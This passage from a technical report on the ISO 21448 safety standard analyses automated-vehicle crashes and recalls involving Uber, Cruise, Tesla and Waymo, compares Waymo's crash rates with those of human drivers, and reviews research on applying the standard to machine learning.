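Failures on public roads involve people who are not expecting a test, and the car's logs often record what the software perceived from moment to moment. In the United States, two federal agencies examine these logs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and makes recommendations. NHTSA, the regulator, looks for defects and can order a recall. For automated driving software, a recall is often only a report to NHTSA about an update that the company has already installed.

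Neither agency sorts causes into the categories of ISO 21448, so describing these cases in terms of triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies is an interpretation of the official findings.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to supervise the car but had been looking at her phone for much of the trip.

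According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was about 110 m away, travelling at about 70 km/h, and could have stopped within 30 m under hard braking. However, the software kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
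| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

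The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car did not brake because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Full braking at the moment of detection would have cut the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

In SOTIF terms, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The unstable labels were a performance insufficiency. The discarded positions, the lack of any provision for such pedestrians and the braking delay were insufficiencies of specification. The hazardous behaviour was the failure to brake. The operator's inattention, which the NTSB named as the probable cause, resembles indirect misuse. The NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators.

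Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history, allow for such crossings and brake without the delay. It also stopped disabling Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

People cross roads between crosswalks every day, so the scenario was known, but Uber had left it out of the specification. Uber had also chosen to delay braking. It accepted the extra risk because it expected the operator to intervene, yet it rarely checked whether operators were watching the road.

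### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m.

Cruise's recall filing and an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise's lawyers commissioned, explain why the car moved a second time. The software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact and lost track of the woman, although her legs were still in a camera's view. Cruise had programmed the car to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, which is often safer than blocking it.

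The triggering condition was thus a collision that left a person under the car. The car misidentified the type of collision and lost track of the pedestrian, which points to performance insufficiencies. It was also allowed to move before it had located her, which can be read as an insufficiency of specification. The hazardous behaviour was pulling over, which was meant as a safety measure. Cruise updated the software of 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after such a collision.

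This combination of events was probably unknown to Cruise. The company estimated that, without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing was unlikely to reveal such a rare event, but an analyst could have asked what happens if the car pulls over with someone underneath it.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The DMV accused the company of misrepresenting safety information and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. According to a California State Assembly paper, the suspension covered both Cruise's deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

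### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance and relying on cameras alone. It added a "degradation detection system" to recognise when visibility was too poor for the cameras. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to compensate for whatever the cameras miss.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that one of them killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the investigation, described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to the conditions. By March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it had narrowed the problem to the degradation detector, which failed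 to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

The upgrade document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records also show crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

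The triggering conditions are glare, fog and airborne dust. The cameras' loss of performance is one insufficiency, and the detector's failure to register that loss is another. The hazardous behaviour is driving on towards a vehicle without braking or warning the driver that the system can no longer detect it. This reading closely follows NHTSA's account and mainly adds the standard's labels.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

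The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Jalopnik, and NHTSA (2026) is examining six more incidents. The latest published step is a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 requests. Among other things, the agency wants to know:

- which visibility conditions FSD cannot recognise;
- how much time passes between an obstruction of the view and an alert;
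- why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime;
- what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this caused more missed detections.

NHTSA also asked for all material underlying an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of cameras' limits, but the letter does not describe its contents. The investigation was still open in September 2026.

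Tesla knew about the scenario, since it had built a detector for it. It is less clear whether the company measured the remaining risk and judged it acceptable, or assumed that the detector and the driver would handle it. The requests for test results, error counts and a list of the misuse Tesla considered should help settle this.

### Field monitoring under Clause 13

Uber's car was still a prototype, but Cruise and Tesla had released their systems to the public. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers this stage after release. The standard's scope includes both achieving safety before release and maintaining it during operation.

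A team can work out much of what to observe from its safety argument. If the team assumed that a condition was rare, it has to check how often cars encounter it. If it relied on attentive drivers or a particular road layout, it has to watch for changes in either. It also has to look for triggering conditions that its analysis missed, including those that didn't lead to a crash.

When an issue appears, the team has to work out what caused it, how severe the harm could be and how often it is likely to recur. The team can then compare the risk with the acceptance criterion. If this takes time, the team can restrict the function in the meantime, for example by excluding certain roads or weather.

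A fleet that meets its acceptance criterion can still be expected to have some events, unless the criterion is zero. Suppose a team accepts one false braking per million km and its fleet drives 3.2 million km a week, about as much as NHTSA reported for Waymo's fleet in October 2025. A fleet exactly at the limit would have four or more false brakings in 40 percent of weeks, so four in one week is weak evidence that the rate is too high. It would have ten or more in fewer than one week in 500, so ten is a strong sign that the rate is too high.

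The team has to reopen the release argument when the evidence contradicts one of its premises. An event rate that is too high contradicts a premise, and a single harmless event can too if it exposes a cause the analysis overlooked. If the team changes the software in response, it returns to Clause 5.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recall filings describe this process at Level 4 in unusual detail. The company's Field Safety Committee reviews events and can restrict driving, and its Safety Board decides on recalls. The table lists six recalls, with an interpretation of each in the standard's terms.

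| Filed | Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Hazardous behaviour | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Performance: wrong prediction of its path | Hit the pickup | Software |
| June 2024 | Pole within the road boundaries | Performance and specification: low damage score, incomplete map | Hit the pole | Software and map |
| May 2025 | Chain or gate across the road | Unclear: detection or response | Hit the barrier | Software |
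| December 2025 | Stopped school bus that the car seemed to be blocking | Specification: wrong priority | Drove on too early | Software |
| May 2026 | Flooded lane on a faster road | Specification: response too weak | Slowed but did not stop | Restricted operation, as an interim measure |
| June 2026 | Closed freeway lanes or ramps | Performance and specification: missed closure, wrong priority | Entered the construction zone | Software and operating procedures |

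The first recall followed two collisions with the same towed pickup truck. One Waymo car hit it in Phoenix in December 2023, and a second hit it several minutes later (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, 2024). Waymo considered the towing configuration exceptionally rare, and the developers probably didn't know about it. But every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a rare object can cause several collisions as it moves through a city.

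The pole collision required four conditions to coincide, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). The map had no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface, the perception system gave the pole a low damage score, the pole was in the car's path, and nothing nearby made the car steer clear of it. The map and the perception system each had a weakness that the other could have covered, which fits the standard's definition of a multiple-point insufficiency. Waymo probably did not know about this combination of conditions.

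Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company had already identified collisions with chains and gates as an area for improvement when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. NHTSA cited seven collisions and Waymo told it of nine more, none of which injured anyone. The cars stayed in service while engineers worked on the software, and the update did not reach the whole fleet until late December. Among the recalls, this is the clearest case of a company treating a known hazard as tolerable for a time. The filing mentions discussions with NHTSA about comparative risk but gives no figures.

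In the flood case, perception worked. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company narrowed the operational design domain the same day through weather controls and map changes. Waymo clearly knew about flooding, because the software could recognise it and the new limits added to existing ones, but it had misjudged how the car should respond on faster roads.

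### School buses and a change to the software

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a rule meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. When the software classified the car as being in the way, it made the car drive on.

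The rule had been there for some time without causing this behaviour. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the software then began to classify the car as blocking school buses. The update exposed an existing insufficiency in another part of the system and led to a new response to a known scenario. Test results from an earlier version can therefore mislead.

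Waymo's monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, and the car had received no citation. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. In December, the Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided on a recall. None of the events had led to a collision.

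The software update did not end the violations. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district counted another violation on 1 December, two weeks after every car had the update.

Another case in Austin had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

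The car's uncertainty about the bus suggests a performance insufficiency, but a person gave the wrong answer. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance that affects a vehicle's decisions, so the developer has to analyse both. One question is whether a car that can detect flashing lights and stop arms should accept "No" without a second check. The other vehicles' behaviour matters when comparing the car with human drivers, but it does not make passing a bus safe for the children crossing in front of it.

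### Construction zones and the California order

The events that led to the sixth recall began at closed freeway ramps in Phoenix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026 and five such events on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

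Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated 3,871 systems in June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote staff could help more. The gradual return to freeways began on 25 June according to the filing, but in late July according to press reports. The dates may differ because the reports refer to passenger rides and the filing to any driverless trip.

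On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, another Waymo appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) relays a newspaper account in which one patrol car moved to block the Waymo, which then changed lanes and slowed.

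The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways from 11 November. Its statement, in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, calls the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The department said the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions in response to the events of 18 May. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. It applies to both the deployment and the driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

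Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, and said it was working with the DMV and other officials to resume service. The suspension affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but trips on ordinary streets continued (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

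Both positions are compatible. No one had been hurt, but road workers have little protection from a car that enters their lane at speed, and the DMV did not have to wait for an injury. In terms of Clause 13, the November entries were evidence against the premise that the June changes had made such entries acceptably rare. The scenario was already well known. It is not yet clear whether the same insufficiencies remained or a new kind of closure exposed another one.

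The traffic break on Interstate 280 is a separate triggering condition because the car had to interpret the movements of patrol cars instead of cones and signs. A fix for construction zones might not have helped the car handle it.

At least 16 entries into construction zones took place on only four days, so treating them as independent events would exaggerate how much is known about the average rate. A few weeks without such an entry after an update would also be weak evidence that the update had worked, since more than five months passed between the entries in May and those in November.

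### Mechanisms and missing rates

Investigators can establish how a failure happened in more detail than crash statistics provide. In the Uber case, they could trace how the software labeled what it detected, to a tenth of a second, and identify the design decisions that contributed to the crash. Engineers can look for the same decisions in other systems, even those with different sensors.

Waymo received 12 citations for the school bus behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about one per 1.2 million miles at the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported. A rate per stopped school bus would be more useful, but the filing does not give the number of stopped buses the cars met. The citation count also excludes events that no officer or bus camera recorded.

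Counts of failures can be incomplete even when the failures lead to crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which it would need to calculate a crash rate.

Failures without consequences are even harder to count. When NHTSA opened the school bus investigation, it did not yet have a list of earlier incidents, but inferred from Waymo's mileage that they were likely. On an empty street, a car can lose track of a pedestrian several times and still pass her safely. Nobody files a report, and only the company can find the error, if it kept the recording and knows what to search for.

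## Crash rates of driverless fleets compared with human drivers

A crash rate requires a count of crashes and the distance driven. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required American companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Waymo is the only driverless operator that publishes enough mileage data for a comparison with human drivers.

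*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The three researchers work for the IIHS, which is funded by insurers. The study is not wholly independent of Waymo, because Waymo supplied the mileage data and two of the researchers had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff.

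From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 64 crashes that a person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas drove about 222 billion miles and had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. Both rates exclude freeways.

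The table gives Waymo's rate as a fraction of the human rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Fraction of human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Waymo hit a car from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| A car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
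| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Where the interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference. The figure for hitting a car from behind is based on only two crashes, but even the upper end of its interval is well below the human rate. Fifty million miles were too few to tell whether the rates of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists differ from those of human drivers.

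Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco result is based on 25 crashes and is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 4 to 56 percent. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher, but this is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, too few to support much of a conclusion.

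### What counts as a crash

Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact that might have caused even slight damage. About half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To make the two sets of crashes comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They disregarded damage to expensive sensors, which a light bump can disable.

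This judgement has a large effect on the comparison. Of 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, the researchers rated 25 as reportable, 39 as maybe reportable and 308 as not reportable. Waymo's crash rate would be about 83 percent higher than the human rate if all 372 counted, and 88 percent lower if only the 25 did. The first comparison is unfair because the human rate includes few minor, non-reportable crashes. The researchers counted the 39 doubtful cases along with the 25, which makes their result less favourable to Waymo.

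Towing is no better as a measure of severity, because fleets tow a car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if it is barely damaged. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crash reports from all operators and found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

Teoh and colleagues complain that the federal data make this work slow and prone to error. They had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, partly because two companies often filed reports on the same crash. Companies had redacted part of nearly every description and all of some. The database also lacks standard codes for crash types and does not distinguish remote driving from remote advice. They want NHTSA to fix these problems and require monthly mileage reports for each location. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said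 the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Its staff described the method in peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the crash and mileage data. Waymo corrects the data on human drivers, whereas IIHS excluded some of the Waymo data.

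| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | Whole urban areas, all vehicle types | Counties that Waymo serves, passenger vehicles, weighted by location |
| Freeways | Excluded | Excluded |
| Unreported injury crashes | Removes minor Waymo crashes | Adds crashes to the human rate |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
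| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes works roughly like this:

B = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − u)

Here rᵢ is the rate of police-reported injury crashes among human drivers in one part of a city, wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, and u is the share of injury crashes that people do not report. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in the centre and one in the suburbs. If they do 30 percent of their driving in the centre, their average rate is 1.9. If Waymo does 80 percent of its driving there, the fair human rate to compare it with is 3.4.

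Waymo uses a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the human benchmark by 1.47. Without this correction, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between places. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

As with fatal crashes, the comparable rate for human drivers is crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. In 2022, the national rate was 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet with the crash rate would make the fleet look far worse than it is.

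The two overall results agree closely, but the results for individual cities differ widely. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about 5.3 times IIHS's 1.27. Under-reporting accounts for a factor of 1.47, which leaves a factor of about 3.6. Much of this remaining gap is probably due to geography, because IIHS's area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the dense city. With its higher benchmark, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS's figures give 76 percent. In Phoenix, Waymo reports the smaller reduction, 71 percent compared with 81 percent from IIHS. The size of the reduction in any one city is therefore much less certain than its direction. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also explain the weak San Francisco result for crashes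 of all severities.

Comparisons based on insurance claims do not rely on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. The study found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Against recent car models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent.

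### Which severities have enough miles

Waymo's published differences and percentages imply the following counts up to June 2026. The last row is an estimate based on IIHS's count of fatal crashes among human drivers.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's count |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
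| Death | About 6 | Not published separately |

The first three rows support a firm conclusion. Three serious crashes is a very small count, but it is still consistent with a true rate of at most about 15 percent of the human rate.

The evidence is weaker for fatal crashes. Human drivers in the four areas IIHS studied were in 4,895 fatal crashes, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles in the IIHS study would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and there would be none a third of the time by chance. Over 271 million miles the expected number is six, and Waymo could have had at most one to show a lower rate with 95 percent confidence. The serious category includes deaths, so Waymo has probably had three fatal crashes at most, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer 15 percent of the time. Waymo also says it has not driven enough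 miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

More driving will settle this only gradually. A fleet with a fifth of the human fatality rate would still have a 34 percent chance of failing the test by having two or more fatal crashes over the same distance.

### Does Waymo meet a positive risk balance?

A positive risk balance requires less harm than human drivers cause. For police-reportable crashes, IIHS's upper limit of 0.40 means that the human benchmark would have to be 2.5 times too high to overturn the result. None of the corrections to the overall averages is nearly that large. Waymo therefore meets the criterion for injuries and serious injuries on surface streets in the cities studied, but this has not yet been shown for deaths.

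Injury figures make driverless cars look somewhat safer than they are, because some of the cars have no occupants to injure. No one was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed. If those crashes had led to injuries, or to unknown outcomes, as often as crashes of occupied cars, IIHS's 81 percent reduction would be roughly 74 percent. Jang compares how severe crashes are once they happen, and attributes about 42 percent of the gap between automated and human-driven cars to the empty cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in crashes with airbag deployment is just as large.

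Empty driving also reduces the overall safety benefit, which depends on crashes per trip rather than per mile. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty and each ride replaces an equally long trip in a private car, the 68 percent reduction per mile becomes 36 percent per trip. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public.

Teoh and colleagues stress that a lower crash rate than the human average does not by itself make a fleet "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. No one can calculate the crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, because there is no reliable data on how many miles they drive.

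### A good average with a serious insufficiency

Crash rates measure the whole service, including faults, remote staff and other people's mistakes, so they are an indirect measure of SOTIF. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of the 64 crashes. That rate, one per five million miles, is more relevant to SOTIF. But the companies wrote the crash descriptions on which such judgements rely. Jang's language model correctly classified only seven of 26 crash reports in which the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle.

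A fleet's average crash rate can hide a rare insufficiency. Suppose Waymo's cars had an insufficiency that seriously injured someone once every 100 million miles, the lower end of Cruise's estimated rate for collisions like the one in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Over 271 million miles, it would add fewer than three serious crashes to the existing three, and the reduction in such crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 95 to about 90 percent. Under Clause 7 of ISO 21448, however, a good average does not make a known danger to particular road users acceptable.

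The figures also leave out hazardous behaviour that hurt nobody, such as Waymo's school bus violations and its entries into construction zones. Waymo has not yet published a crash rate for freeways, where some of those entries took place.

### Other cities, software versions and makers

The results come from a few cities without appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) notes analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Moving to a snowy city changes both the triggering conditions and the human benchmark. Good results in Phoenix are a reason to expect the system to be competent elsewhere, but they do not measure how its detectors handle snow-covered lane markings.

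Waymo also pools data from different software versions. Its fleet total rose from 220.6 million miles in March 2026 to 271.3 million in June. If an update had doubled the injury rate for those three months, the reported reduction would have fallen only from 82 to about 79 percent. Detecting such a change requires analysing each period separately, with far fewer miles and wider confidence intervals.

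Other makers have no crash rate to compare. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but did not have the matching mileage. They considered the Cruise car a likely or possible main contributor in 22 percent of these crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. Most of Cruise's crashes happened in San Francisco, so the difference may partly reflect the city's streets.

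Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. Among rear-end crashes above a set severity, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often. The ratio is similar when Waymo is excluded, but so few cases remain that its interval runs from zero to 0.45. Since the comparison leaves out frequency, a company's cars could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

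### The case for judging by outcomes

Some safety advocates think measured results should count for more than documents about how a company works. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants the technology "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a viral video or an isolated incident. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes an essay by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who uses Waymo's data to argue for wider adoption on medical grounds.

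Their argument is strong. A safety case can follow every clause of a standard and still rest on a threshold that nobody derived from harm, as SMIRK's did. Crash data can be used without a complete list of triggering conditions, because they include crashes from unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones. Delay can also lead to injuries. When its fleet was driving over four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing a serious-injury crash every eight days, which would be about 45 a year. A regulator who kept such a fleet off the road until its safety documentation was perfect would have to justify the injuries it could have prevented.

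Once a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles on similar roads, its crash record deserves more weight than an auditor's opinion of the company's procedures. A crash record cannot replace analysis and testing before release, because a new developer does not have one yet. Waymo uses its safety case, not its crash statistics, to decide whether a release is "safe enough".

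## Expert reviews and criticism of the standard for machine learning

Evidence of how much ISO 21448 contributes to a driving service's safety, and of where the standard falls short, comes mainly from researchers who review the field and engineers who apply the standard to machine-learning systems. Crash records show neither, because they measure the safety of the whole service.

### What the research literature covers

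Milin Patel, Rolf Jung and Marzana Khatun present *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) as the first systematic review of the subject. A systematic review uses fixed search terms and selection rules so that others can repeat it.

The reviewers' search returned 1,014 records. Removing duplicates and applying rules on date, language and title left 550. Screening titles and abstracts left 204, and 96 of these met three quality criteria, such as peer review by a journal or conference. The reviewers dropped another 44 because they were extended versions of other work or added little. They report a final set of 51 papers, although 96 minus 44 is 52.

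The miscount matters less than the final exclusion of papers judged to add little, because another team might disagree about which papers those are. The search also required terms for both SOTIF and automated driving systems, so it could miss research that described the same problem in other terms. Its 2018 start date excluded Salay and colleagues' 2017 analysis of machine learning under ISO 26262.

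The reviewers found two main gaps. Researchers do not know how best to include drivers' behaviour in a SOTIF analysis, and they have no common criteria for judging whether a SOTIF measure works. The reviewers describe the strengths and difficulties of 14 groups of methods but cannot rank them by how much risk they remove. Several of the underlying papers describe methods that were tested on a single function or not yet tried in real traffic.

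Patel, Jung and Khatun also cite a 2024 study that found gaps in how ISO 21448 treats external interfaces. A driverless car might, for example, use a display to tell pedestrians that it will wait. A pedestrian who misreads the display could step into the road at the wrong moment, even if the car's perception is working well.

### What engineers report

The SOTIF process starts with a specification, which engineers find hard to write for learned perception. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies. The interviewees struggled to write requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and operational design domains instead. They also had trouble specifying rare cases, training data and labels, and trouble detecting when a car has left its domain.

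Specifications also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" for the backlog that builds up when a system changes faster than its requirements. Suppose a team retrains a network to predict pedestrians' movements three seconds ahead instead of two. If the requirements still specify two seconds, the testers may never test the third second. A new camera can cause similar trouble if the team postpones recalibrating the software that combines its images with lidar data.

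One machine-learning engineer told the researchers that when an update makes some results worse, the main requirement is that "even if there is a regression, it is justified by an improvement somewhere else". This rule is a reasonable way to choose between two networks, but it can conflict with Clause 7 of ISO 21448, under which good results elsewhere do not excuse a known danger to particular road users. A team that accepts a few more missed cyclists in return for far fewer missed cars has to show that the risk to cyclists is still reasonable.

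Two researchers independently categorized the interview statements with fairly consistent results. Their agreement was 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. However, many of the published quotations show only that requirements change, and the researchers inferred the link to missed updates. The study also does not measure how often an outdated requirement affected a car on the road.

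The interview studies overlap geographically. Saeeda and Abraham describe practice in the Swedish car industry, and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) recruited its participants through contacts there. Most of Habibullah's team worked at the same Gothenburg universities as Saeeda and Abraham. Agreement among these studies is therefore good evidence about one well-connected group of companies, but weaker evidence about developers in China or the United States.

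An older questionnaire, reported in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), reached a wider group but included fewer specialists. Of the 49 practitioners surveyed, 20 worked mainly on cars and eight knew nothing about machine learning. Thirty rated simulated test cases as a moderately or extremely promising way to test learned systems. ISO did not publish criteria for judging whether a simulation is good enough for such tests until October 2026.

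Companies have started to write their own guidance. Paul Schmitt of Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, complained at an industry congress that safety standards emphasize managing risk but don't give clear guidance on how to do so for machine learning. He was presenting Torc's own method, developed with the testing company TÜV Rheinland, so he had an interest in pointing out the gap, but his complaint matches what the interviewed engineers reported.

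### Linking the vehicle to the model

Simon Burton, whose view that a safe average is not enough came up earlier, has worked on this gap for several years. In 2026, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti compared the assurance of learned systems with established principles of software safety. They identified three weaknesses:

- developers cannot trace safety criteria for the vehicle down to the metrics they use for the model;
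- specifications are incomplete;
- test results give little confidence about performance on the road.

These weaknesses reinforce each other. A team might accept one collision per million kilometres and measure its detector by mean average precision, with nothing to connect the two numbers. Salay and colleagues showed that a connection is possible by deriving a detector requirement from a crash rate, but their calculation depends on doubtful assumptions about independent errors. If the specification does not mention children at dusk, the team might not collect test images of them. Even if it does collect some, a few hundred images cannot support a claim of a very low miss rate.

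Burton and colleagues propose causal models and repeated reassessment. A causal model sets out how a weakness in development could lead to harm. For example, too few dusk images in the training data could cause the detector to miss children in many successive frames, which could delay braking until a collision is unavoidable. Engineers can then look for evidence on each link, such as by counting the images, measuring how long the misses last, and testing how late the car can brake. If a test contradicts the model, they revise it, improve the system and assess the safety argument again.

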